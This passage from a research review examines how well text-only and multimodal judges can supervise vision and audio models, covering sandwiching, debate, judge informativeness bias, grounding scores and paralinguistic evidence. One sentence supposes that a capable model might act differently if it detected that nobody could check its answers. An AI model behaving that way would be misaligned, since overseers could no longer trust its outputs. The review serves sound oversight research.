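With images, the researchers create the less knowledgeable group by withholding the picture. This is easy to do, and the answers are easy to score when the picture shows something anyone can read, such as a sign. For specialised images, even the people who can see the picture may not know enough to score the answers. Ahmed and colleagues had two people label responses to wrong images, many of them medical, that were of the same kind as the right ones. The two disagreed on 46 of 140 responses, compared with 13 of 140 when the images were blank.

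Results from sandwiching may not carry over to inputs that nobody can check, such as readings from a new kind of sensor or a recording that no longer exists. In addition to computing the final score, researchers use answer keys to choose prompts, decide when to stop training and discard ambiguous questions. Without a key, a developer training a student on weak labels would not know when to stop to keep it from learning too many of the supervisor's errors.

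The remaining questions are also unrepresentative because Yang and colleagues discarded any that reviewers could not make unambiguous. The benchmark therefore favours details that sighted people agree on. A method may work well on those and badly on a faint shadow in a sonar image. A capable model might also behave differently if it could detect that nobody could check its answers.

Researchers can test part of this by developing a method on some kinds of image and then applying it, unchanged, to a new kind. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their training ten times, each time leaving out one of ten kinds of image, and then tested the model on the missing kind. Mirages fell every time, to an average of 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when training included all ten. They remained most common for chest X-rays. This is encouraging, but the model had already learned to recognise blank and mismatched pictures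 from the other kinds of image, so the test doesn't show whether the method would help a model that misreads a new kind.

### A decisive experiment

To test whether a text-only judge's feedback improves perception, a study could train three copies of one vision-language model on the same images and questions in the same format. The first copy learns from the verdicts of a text-only judge that has read descriptions and arguments from two models that can see the images. The second learns from the same judge's answers when it has only the question and the options. The third learns from the answers of people who can see the images, which provides a ceiling.

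If the second copy improves as much as the first, the gain comes from the judge's knowledge and reasoning, because the feedback contained no information about the image. Each copy needs several training runs because results can vary between runs. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times with the same method, its final mirage rate ranged from 5.5% to 14.4%.

The researchers would then compare the three copies with the original model on new, unpublished photographs:

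1. **Swapped images.** The photographs come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the spelling of a sign, and the model answers the same question about both. It succeeds only if it is right both times. A model that always answers MOTEL is right half the time but never succeeds on a pair. One that reads ordinary signs perfectly and MMOTEL 70% of the time is right 85% of the time and succeeds on 70% of the pairs. The questions should require almost no reasoning.
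2. **No image.** The model answers ordinary benchmark questions without the image, from an unchanged prompt, to show whether it has become better at guessing.
3. **Matched length and an unfamiliar reader.** Every copy describes each photograph in about 100 words. A model from another family and a group of people, none of whom took part in the training, answer questions from these descriptions.
4. **Claims that no question covers.** People who can see the photographs check a random sample of these claims without knowing which copy wrote them. They report the number of false claims per description as well as the share that are true.
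5. **Cases where the models agreed.** People check about 400 randomly chosen training questions on which the two sighted models gave the same answer. If 20% of those answers are wrong, as for the two Molmo models on MME, a sample of this size would estimate the rate to within about 4 points.

The first four tests should give different patterns depending on what the training changed:

| Test | The model sees more | It reports more of what it saw | It guesses better |
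|---|---|---|---|
| Both photographs in a pair right | Rises | No change | No change |
| Score without the image | No change | No change | Rises |
| Unfamiliar reader's score | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Share of untested claims that are true | Rises | Little change | Little change or falls |

Real training would probably produce a mixture of these effects, and the size of each change would show which effect was largest. The fifth test covers errors that both sighted models make, which never reach the judge. The paired photographs should include some details that the audit shows both models misread. If the first copy improves on other pairs but not on those, its perception has improved only where the two models made different mistakes.

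## How far can judges that see the image be trusted to check the results?

Studies of text-only supervision often use another vision-language model to score the results. But a judge that receives an image might not use it. If it decides mostly from the wording, it has the same weakness as a text-only judge.

### A preference for the more informative answer

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave judges an image, a question and two answers, and counted a choice as correct if it matched what people preferred. They used two benchmarks, one from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, and a harder one called VL-RewardBench. They then removed the image:

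| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 42.6% |

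The image never added more than about 4 points, and on the first benchmark two judges did slightly better without it.

Zou and colleagues trace this to what they call informativeness bias. An informative answer adds explanations, facts or context to a minimal reply. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each question and both answers, without the image, and pick the more informative answer. On the first benchmark, people had preferred that answer in about 68% of cases. Zou and colleagues take the other 32% to mean that people chose the less informative answer because of correctness.

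The bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between these two groups of cases. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they did not, a bias of 59 points. The second figure is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The bias was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60.2 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length does not explain the whole bias. When the two answers were about equally long, the bias was still between 34 and 45 points for the four judges tested.

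These figures also imply that always choosing the more informative answer would be right about 68% of the time. None of the eight judges in the study clearly beat that rate when shown the image. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.6%.

The judges sometimes chose a wrong answer even when they could recognize the problem. One question asked for the name of a park, but the image did not show the name. One answer said that the name was not visible, and the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, but when asked the question directly, the same model replied that the image did not reveal it. Zou and colleagues found other cases in which a judge contradicted its own answer.

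This bias matters here because training a model to write useful captions makes the captions more informative. It could help explain why Tang and colleagues' judge rated the CapRL model's captions well above the starting model's, even though the CapRL captions were no more faithful.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH. The judge first rewrites both answers, using the image to correct or remove whatever it does not support. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text, then compares the original answers with that text. They also tried a simpler version, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses its own answer as the reference. These are GPT-4o's results on the first benchmark:

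| Method | All cases | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

When a judge used its own answer as the reference, it often rejected true details in a candidate answer because its own answer had left them out. BIRCH avoids this by starting the reference from the candidate answers. It improved every judge on both benchmarks, by about 2.6 to 9.8 points, but roughly doubled the time per verdict. GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the cases where the less informative answer was better. Sometimes it failed to remove a false claim from the reference, and sometimes it preferred the more informative answer even when the reference was accurate.

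Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, also make the judge describe the images first. It then lists the claims in each response and checks them against its description before giving scores. Without training, this raised one model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning, with 500 cases of each. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones or with images from other cases, accuracy fell close to chance, so this judge evidently did use the images. But in the editing task the responses are themselves images, so a judge without them has almost nothing to compare.

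### Missed errors and unstable verdicts

Another way to test a judge is to damage an answer on purpose and check whether the judge detects the damage. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) did this with more than 4,000 cases and 40 kinds of damage, including invented objects and wrong spatial relations. The cases covered both text about images and images generated from text. The four vision-language models tested missed some kinds of error more than half the time. They had particular trouble with spatial errors and with small errors in how objects and their properties go together, and they often failed to penalise invented content that contradicted the image. The judges were more reliable when they compared two answers than when they scored one at a time, but they still missed errors. Comparison is usually not possible when a judge checks a caption claim by claim, because there is no second answer.

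Judges can also react to an image when they should not. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language models whether phrases such as "kick the bucket" were figurative or literal in 200 sentences, and told them to decide from the sentence alone. Adding an image of the phrase's meaning in that sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding an image of the other meaning changed 19.4%. As a control, they kept the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of the labels.

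When the two images led the models to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown, so the models were not simply following the pictures. Agreement with people also barely changed, at 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading one, because the images corrected about as many labels as they made wrong.

This task is about text, so it does not show how judges behave when the image matters. But it exposes a weakness in the test that Zou and colleagues used. Suppose an image changes 20 of a judge's 100 verdicts, 10 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, even though the image affected the judge. A small gain in accuracy therefore shows that the image did not help much, but not that the judge ignored it.

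### The image or a description of it?

If judges make so little use of images, a written description might serve them just as well. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* tested this in 2024 by replacing the image with a detailed description, generated by GPT-4V, or with nothing. GPT-4V's own results as a judge were:

| What GPT-4V received | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with people on pairs, ties excluded |
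|---|---|---|
| The image | 0.490 | 77.3% |
| A description | 0.435 | 87.8% |
| Neither | 0.299 | 86.8% |

The judge scored single answers almost as well with the description as with the image, and much better than with neither. When choosing between two answers, it appeared to do better with the description than with the image, but it did nearly as well with neither. The last two rows also come from a 10% sample of the cases, so the comparison with the image is rough.

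*MLLM-as-a-Judge* concludes that image descriptions greatly improve text-only judges, but not all the models it tested improved. Mixtral-8x7b, which cannot process images, agreed with people on 73.1% of pairs without a description and 54.3% with one. GPT-3.5 also did worse with descriptions, and Llama 2 had mixed results. Long descriptions may have distracted these older models more than they helped.

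*VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that watched the video with text-only judges that read a description of it by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Two tests measured how closely a judge's ranking of answers matched the intended ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The third, LongVideoBench, measured how reliably the judge rated a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | Input | VideoJudgeLLaVA | VideoJudgeVCG | LongVideoBench |
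|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Description | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Description | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Description | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Video | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Video | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that access to the video is crucial. The table supports this mainly for the two largest video judges, which were also larger than any of the text-only judges. The 7-billion-parameter video judge did worse on LongVideoBench than much smaller text-only judges. In the first two tests, models produced and checked the intended ratings, so a high score there doesn't necessarily mean that a judge agrees with people.

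A judge that reads a description instead of the image also inherits the describer's mistakes. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B overlooks an event, the judge may reject a true answer that mentions it. Keeping the image and adding a caption does not solve inattention either. When Zou and colleagues gave judges the image along with a caption the judges had written themselves, accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every case.

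### Did the judge ignore the image or miss the edit?

A more direct test of whether a judge uses an image is to edit the image so that a false statement becomes true, then check whether the judge changes its verdict to match. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that this test's results are easy to misinterpret.

Suppose a bar in a chart has a height of 40 and a text says that it is 60. A judge that reads the chart should reject the text. The experimenter redraws the bar at 60 and leaves the text alone, and the judge should now accept it. Some judges might change their verdict after any alteration to the file, so the experimenter also tries a harmless edit, which re-encodes the original image without changing what it shows. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two rates of change:

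VGS = Δ_flip − Δ_null

Δ_flip = Pr[J(X̃, R) ≠ J(X, R)]

Δ_null = Pr[J(X⁺, R) ≠ J(X, R)]

Here J is the judge's verdict, R is the text, X is the original image, X̃ is the image that makes the text true, and X⁺ is the re-encoded original. A judge that ignores the image scores 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, but so does one that is always wrong, because the score measures only whether the image affects the verdict.

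A low score may mean that the judge ignored the image, or that it looked at the image but failed to register that the bar had changed. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the perceptibility confound. To resolve it, they add a test in which the judge scores both the correct text (40) and the false text (60) against the original, unedited chart. The judge's detection rate, or GEDR, is the share of cases in which it gives the correct text the higher score. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image will prefer the correct one no more than half the time, so a detection rate reliably above one half shows that the judge is using the image.

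The two tests together also give an estimate of how often the judge missed the edit. Let π₁ be the probability that the judge reads the original image correctly and π₂ the probability that it reads the edited one correctly. Then:

π₁ − π₂ = (GEDR − VGS) − Δ_null

The identity depends on three assumptions:

1. The judge reads a value from the image, and the image affects its verdict only through whether that value matches the text. Any randomness in the judge is the same for every version of the image.
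2. The correct and false texts are equally plausible without the image, and the judge scores both by the same rule. It then scores the correct text higher exactly when it reads the original image correctly, so GEDR = π₁.
3. When the judge misreads the original image, it never happens to read the value given in the false text. The false text then never matches its reading of the original, and its verdict changes exactly when it reads the edited image correctly, so Δ_flip = π₂.

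It follows that VGS = π₂ − Δ_null, and subtracting this from GEDR gives the identity. For example, LLaVA-OneVision had a detection rate of 0.65 on charts, a grounding score of 0.21 and a Δ_null of 0.03, so the estimated difference is 0.65 − 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.41. On these assumptions, the model read 65% of the original charts correctly but only 24% of the edited ones.

Here, a judge's "reading" is the value its verdict uses. A judge that detects the new height but bases its verdict on the height it expected has therefore also missed the edit, so the identity does not explain why a judge misses an edit. The grounding score cannot exceed the detection rate as long as editing does not make the value easier to read. Under that condition, the score can understate a judge's attention to ordinary images but cannot overstate it.

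The third assumption fails when there are only two possible values. If a sign's text can only be MOTEL or MMOTEL, a judge that misreads one must read it as the other, so the identity no longer holds in this form.

### Nine judges, four small sets of images

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on 100 charts from ChartQA, 104 cases from HallusionBench (a test of hallucination and visual illusion), 16 bar charts from MathVista and 22 maps from ScienceQA. The table gives each judge's average over the four sets:

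| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Estimated missed edits (π₁ − π₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
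| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The grounding score was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and image set. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL on the 16 MathVista charts, where changing a few verdicts would have reversed the order. On the two larger sets, the typical judge registered only about half of the edits whose original value it could read.

The most striking case is Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA. Each map of the United States had one state highlighted, and the text named a capital. The judge scored the correct capital higher than the false one on all 22 maps, a detection rate of 1.00. But its verdict never changed, either when an edit highlighted the state that matched the false capital or after the harmless edit. Its grounding score was therefore 0.00, the same as for a judge that ignores the image.

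The detection rate rules out that explanation. Judges without the image reached at most 0.64 on these maps, and a judge with that chance of success would be right 22 times in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts. But the identity gives 1.00 − 0.00 − 0.00 = 1.00, which would mean that Llama read every original map correctly and every edited map wrongly. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the cause was the cut-off used to turn the judge's numerical scores into verdicts. The judge's average score moved from 8.2 to 6.5 when the map changed, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off. They also asked the judge directly what the maps showed, and its rate of correct readings differed by 0.86 from the detection rate that should have equalled it, so the assumptions behind the identity do not hold here.

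Khanbayov and Kurban present this as a false alarm that could lead an auditor to discard a usable judge. That is fair if the judge will be used to compare two answers. It would be useless for passing or failing single answers on these cases, because it gave the same verdict on a text when the text was false and when the edit had made it true, so one of the two verdicts was always wrong.

They count six such false alarms, where the grounding score was below 0.20 and the detection rate above one half. In four of them, the detection rate was between 0.51 and 0.58 on at most 104 cases each, so chance could explain the excess over one half. Only Llama on the maps and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench (0.71) are clearly above one half. HallusionBench and MathVista also have only two possible values per question, so ChartQA is the only large set on which the identity's third assumption is plausible.

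There is also no direct evidence that judges miss edits because the edits are hard to see. If that were the reason, judges should have registered larger changes to a bar more easily. Khanbayov and Kurban varied the size of the change for four judges. Larger changes did not raise the score for three of them, and the fourth judge's score hardly varied.

Eight of the nine judges are a generation behind the frontier. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the one current model, had the highest grounding score, so newer judges may use images better. Before testing one further model, Qwen3-VL-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban recorded a prediction that its grounding score would be lower than its detection rate. This held on all four sets, but on charts its grounding score was only 0.04 and its detection rate only 0.21, so a recent model is not necessarily a good judge.

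Neither test predicted how well a judge picks the right answer from several. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest detection rate on charts, but when given one correct description of a chart and several false ones, it chose a false one 11% of the time, the best result of the eight judges tested. Llama-3.2-Vision chose a false one 71% of the time.

### Reading a gain that a model scored

A referee can make many mistakes and still detect a real improvement, provided that it makes the same mistakes before and after training. Let c be the share of a captioner's claims that are true, m the share of its false claims that the referee accepts, and f the share of its true claims that the referee rejects. Then:

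measured correctness = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)m = m + c(1 − f − m)

If m is 0.4 and f is 0.05, the referee measures a real gain of 10 points as 5.5 points, which is smaller than the real gain but in the same direction.

Training can change m, the share of false claims the referee accepts, and so raise measured correctness when the captions are no more accurate. Suppose 80% of the claims are true both before and after training, but the referee accepts 50% of the false ones afterwards instead of 40%. Measured correctness then rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points. This could happen if the new captions replace invented objects with spatial errors, which judges find harder to catch, or if the false claims become more detailed and convincing. It is most likely when the referee also supplied the reward, because training then favours the errors that the referee accepts.

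The gain in factuality that Xing and colleagues measured for their image captioner was less than two points, as was the overall gain in correctness that Tang and colleagues measured for theirs. Changes this small cannot establish that captions became more or less faithful, even with a large sample of images. The rise of about 5 points in VCap is harder to attribute to the referee accepting more false claims. If roughly a quarter of the claims were false, the referee's rate of accepting false claims would have to rise by about 20 points to produce that change.

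Researchers can check for such a change by adapting the detection test. They would insert known errors into captions from both the untrained and the trained model, then have the referee check these captions in the same format used for scoring. With 400 inserted errors in each set, a difference of 10 percentage points in the share it catches would be clearly larger than chance variation. Inserted errors are probably easier to catch than misreadings the referee shares with the captioner, so people who can see the images still need to check a sample of the claims the referee accepted.

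## What changes when the input is sound?

Much of what matters in a recording may be speech, which a speech recogniser can turn into text. A text-only judge can therefore read part of the evidence directly, which is rarely possible with a photograph. The judge may get a transcript, a description written by the model that hears the recording, or both.

A plain transcript keeps the words but leaves out tone of voice, who is speaking, pauses, overlapping voices and background sounds. A written description can include all of these, but the supervisor then has to trust whoever wrote it.

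### One word, two meanings

Suppose someone asks a colleague how a meeting went and she says "fine", sincerely in one recording and sarcastically in another. The transcripts are identical, so if both recordings are equally likely, a judge that reads only the transcript will be right half the time about whether she was sincere. A model that hears the recording could add that she drew out the word and sounded weary. But the judge can't check that claim from the transcript, and a dishonest debater could make it about the sincere recording too.

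Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers a way to measure what a transcript loses:

acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here I(A; Y) is the information that the audio gives about the answer to a question, and I(T; Y) is the information that the transcript gives. If the colleague is sincere half the time, the audio gives 1 bit about whether her tone is sincere and the transcript gives none, so the surplus is 1 bit. If the question is which word she said, an accurate transcript leaves no surplus. A text-only judge can therefore have all the information it needs for one question about a recording and none for another question about the same recording.

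### A second witness for the words

A speech recogniser is inexpensive to run and produces a transcript that neither debater controls. In *Closing the Verification Loop*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) checked about 50,000 detailed captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro by comparing 36,809 quotations of speech from them with the output of a separate recogniser, Qwen3-ASR. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the reference, was 9.21%.

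This figure measures disagreement between Gemini and the recogniser, and some of the errors are probably the recogniser's. A judge could still use such a tool much as judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments used verified quotations. But a transcript is another model's report, and the recogniser may make the same mistakes as a debater, such as replacing an unusual name with a common one.

Recognisers can also hold up well in noise. Billa compared models that process speech directly with a pipeline in which the speech recogniser Whisper passes its transcript to a language model. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, the pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points across the tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them.

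Music, environmental sounds and emotion have no text form comparable to a transcript of speech. A musical score records the notes but not how a particular singer sounds, and one listener may call a noise a clatter while another calls it a rattle. To check captions for sounds other than speech, Ma and colleagues needed a second model that takes audio as input. It confirmed 94.6% of 3,985 claims that a particular sound occurred. This suggests that the captions rarely invent sounds, but the check did not test what they say about tone or mood.

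### Answering without listening

Text-only models do surprisingly well on tests of hearing. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight audio models the questions from three benchmarks with and without the recordings. They also tested the text-only language models from which developers had built the audio models. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Benchmark | Audio model, with sound | Audio model, without sound | Original text-only model | Chance |
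|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 25.9 |

Without the audio, the audio models kept 45% of their above-chance score on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro. Some questions can be answered from the text alone, such as one that asks for the source of a "moo" sound. The audio models also guessed better than the language models they were built from, so audio training seems to have taught them something about typical questions and answers.

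*MMAU-Pro* (2025) reported scores of 16% to 30% for text-only models and concluded that its questions require listening. Foo and colleagues later measured 41.0% for a newer text-only model, Qwen3-30B. The scoring may have differed, but newer language models may also be better at guessing the answers without the audio.

The sound also mattered more for some subjects than for others. Removing it lowered the score by 27.7 points on MMAU's speech questions but by only 2.9 on MMAU-Pro's questions about other sounds. A higher score on those MMAU-Pro questions is therefore weak evidence of better hearing.

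Foo and colleagues found that a fragment of the clip seemed to be enough for models to answer about 96% of the questions that needed sound. This would suit a debate in which each side points to the few seconds that support its case. However, they counted a question as answered if the model was right on any fragment. A model guessing independently among four options on each of five fragments would be right at least once 76% of the time.

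### Do speech models use more than the words?

If a speech model bases its answers mainly on the words, a text-only judge with a good transcript has nearly all the evidence the model uses. Billa tested this with clips from television shows, where the task was to identify the speaker's emotion (seven options) or decide whether a line was sarcastic (two options):

| System | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
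| Whisper transcript read by Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Ultravox | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 68.1% |

The three open speech models did worse than the transcript pipeline on emotion, and none clearly beat it on sarcasm, where Phi-4's one-point lead is well within chance for 690 clips. Gemini did better than the pipeline on sarcasm, but it may simply reason better than the 7-billion-parameter model that read the transcripts.

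Billa also paired Whisper with the language model inside each open speech model, to separate hearing from reasoning. When Ultravox and its matching pipeline both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. When both misclassified an emotion, they chose the same wrong one 68% of the time, so the two systems differed more when the voice mattered.

Billa then removed information from the models' internal activity. Removing the part that predicts the text reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task. Removing the part that carries pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's score by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, which suggests that it retained these cues but hardly used them. Qwen2-Audio lost 18 points on emotion, but it lost even more when Billa removed a larger, random part, so the 18-point drop is weak evidence that it relied on the voice.

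Measurements of attention, which governs how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, give a different result. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, divide the average attention to a piece of text by the average attention to a piece of the other input. A ratio above 1 indicates what they call text dominance. For Qwen2-Audio on emotional speech, the ratio was 1.02 in the first layers, 3.24 in the middle and 1.16 in the last, compared with 157.53 in the last layers of one video model.

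Text dominance therefore looks mild for sound, but the evidence comes from one audio model on one dataset. The ratio also depends on input length. When Wu and colleagues repeated the audio ten times, which added no information, the ratio rose from 1.16 to 8.70 in the last layers. They caution that attention does not show what causes an answer, and Qwen2-Audio's near-chance score on sarcasm supports this caution.

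### Judges that hear the voice

A developer could leave questions about tone to a judge that takes audio input, but such judges often ignore tone. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested them with pairs of recordings like the two versions of "fine". They synthesised 189 remarks, each in two emotions, and wrote a suitable reply to each version. The judge heard one version and chose between the two replies. A judge that ignored the voice would choose the same reply for both versions and so be right exactly half the time.

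Without a hint to listen for emotion, the eleven judges scored between 48.8% and 55.2%. Miller and colleagues also let the judges hear both versions and match each to its reply. Some of the results were:

| Judge | One version | One version, with hint | Both versions | Both versions, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
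| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0% | 47.1% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

The Gemini models could evidently hear the difference, but they seldom used it when given only one recording, which is what a judge normally gets. Five human listeners scored between 62% and 100% on this task, so it was not easy for everyone. In a second task, the right reply depended on when a speaker became frustrated during a conversation. People scored 88% to 92%, while no judge exceeded 53% without a hint.

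Other comparisons found similar results. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked audio judges to compare 5,175 pairs of clips on style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender. The judges scored 32 percentage points below people on average, and did especially badly when the right answer was a tie. *ParaS2S* (2025) reports that audio judges tend to infer the tone from the words. Its remedy is to train them on the same words spoken in many styles, so that the words no longer predict the answer.

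A text-only judge may do better than one that hears the audio if somebody writes the missing sounds into the transcript. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared models' ratings of spoken conversations with people's. When the models judged raw audio, correlations for tone and background sound fell as low as 0.10 for GPT-4o Realtime and 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4, reading transcripts with tags such as "[laughs]", reached 0.89 for tone and 0.88 for background sound. These are different models, and the tags made Claude's task much easier. A judge that reads "[laughs]" doesn't have to recognise laughter, but it depends on whoever added the tag.

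### Rewards from a reader that cannot hear

Developers have also adapted usefulness rewards to sound. In *AudioMap*, Rong, Ma and colleagues (2026) first trained a captioner to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions of recordings. They then rewarded it according to how well a text-only reader could answer multiple-choice questions from its captions. A right answer earned 1 point, "not given" earned −0.5 and a wrong answer earned −1. A second reward compared the times the caption gave for particular events with the correct times.

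| Stage of training | Omni-Cloze | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.0 | 62.8 | 50.8 |
| After imitating Gemini's captions | 59.7 | 70.6 | 60.6 |
| After the rewards | 64.6 | 72.4 | 63.3 |

In all three tests, a reader answers from the caption alone; in Omni-Cloze, it fills in details missing from a reference description. Most of the improvement came from training the captioner to imitate a stronger model that takes audio input. The rewards added less, but their gains carried over to a different reader. Captioners trained with a reader from the Gemma or Mistral family gained 1.9 and 1.4 points on MMAR, respectively, when Qwen read their captions.

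Rong and colleagues penalise wrong answers more than missing ones to discourage speculation, but the penalty is fairly weak. When a question depends on a detail that has probability p of being right, including the detail scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while leaving it out scores −0.5. The captioner therefore does better on average by including any detail that is more than 25% likely to be true. A false detail that matches none of the options may score no worse than an omission, because the reader can reply "not given".

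A similar reward achieved much less in *Closing the Verification Loop*, where a text-only reader's scores determined how strongly the captioner was trained to imitate or avoid each caption. Used alone, this reward raised Omni-Cloze accuracy from 57.10% to 57.28%.

Ma and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write captions from video and sound, then revise them by asking itself questions and answering them from the sound alone. With the revised captions, the reader answered 68.1% of questions correctly, up from 59.5%, and 4.7% incorrectly, up from 3.0%. It responded "not given" less often, but when it did give an answer, it was wrong 6.4% of the time, up from 4.8%. The revised captions were more useful but slightly less reliable on the points they covered, perhaps because the added details were harder to hear.

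The audio experiment closest to consultancy is by Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Cap*:

1. A model that hears describes the recording.
2. A text-only model reads the description and asks about something it leaves unclear.
3. A second model that hears answers the question.
4. The text-only model asks more questions or stops, then writes the final caption.

Ma and colleagues reward a question by scoring all the information gathered, scoring it again without that question and its answer, and subtracting a small penalty from the difference. A question that brings out nothing new gets no reward. Accuracy on MMAR rose from 58.6% to 64.1% over the whole training, and the largest single gain (2.5 points) came from training the model that answers the questions.

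Unlike the judge in consultancy, the text-only questioner does not decide whether an answer is true. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot detect unsupported claims if its fixed questions do not cover them. The final captions scored within a point of AudioMap's on four benchmarks. Both systems started from the same 7-billion-parameter audio model, so it is unclear how much the questioning added.

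### Which findings from images carry over

None of these audio studies stages a debate before a judge that cannot hear, or trains a model on such a judge's choices between competing answers. Predictions about how either method would work with sound have to come from the experiments with images and text.

The limit on what a judge can learn from a debate transcript applies to sound without further assumptions, because it depends only on how much the transcript would differ between two possible recordings. The improvement that Adhikari and Lapata found with debate carries over only if audio models disagree about similar things, with enough disputes about reasoning for the judge to resolve. For spoken words, a reliable speech recogniser would make debate more like the experiments with verified quotations, where debate worked well. For tone of voice, the judge would have only the debaters' conflicting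 accounts.

Training on the judge's verdicts may not teach a student to hear tone, because the judge would probably guess the tone from the words and the student could learn to copy those guesses.

Miller and colleagues' recordings could test this. Two audio models would argue over which reply suits a recording, and a text-only judge would read the transcript and their arguments. A student model would train on the judge's verdicts, then choose replies to new remarks, each recorded in two versions with the same words. If the student had learned to guess from the words alone, it would choose the same reply to both versions.
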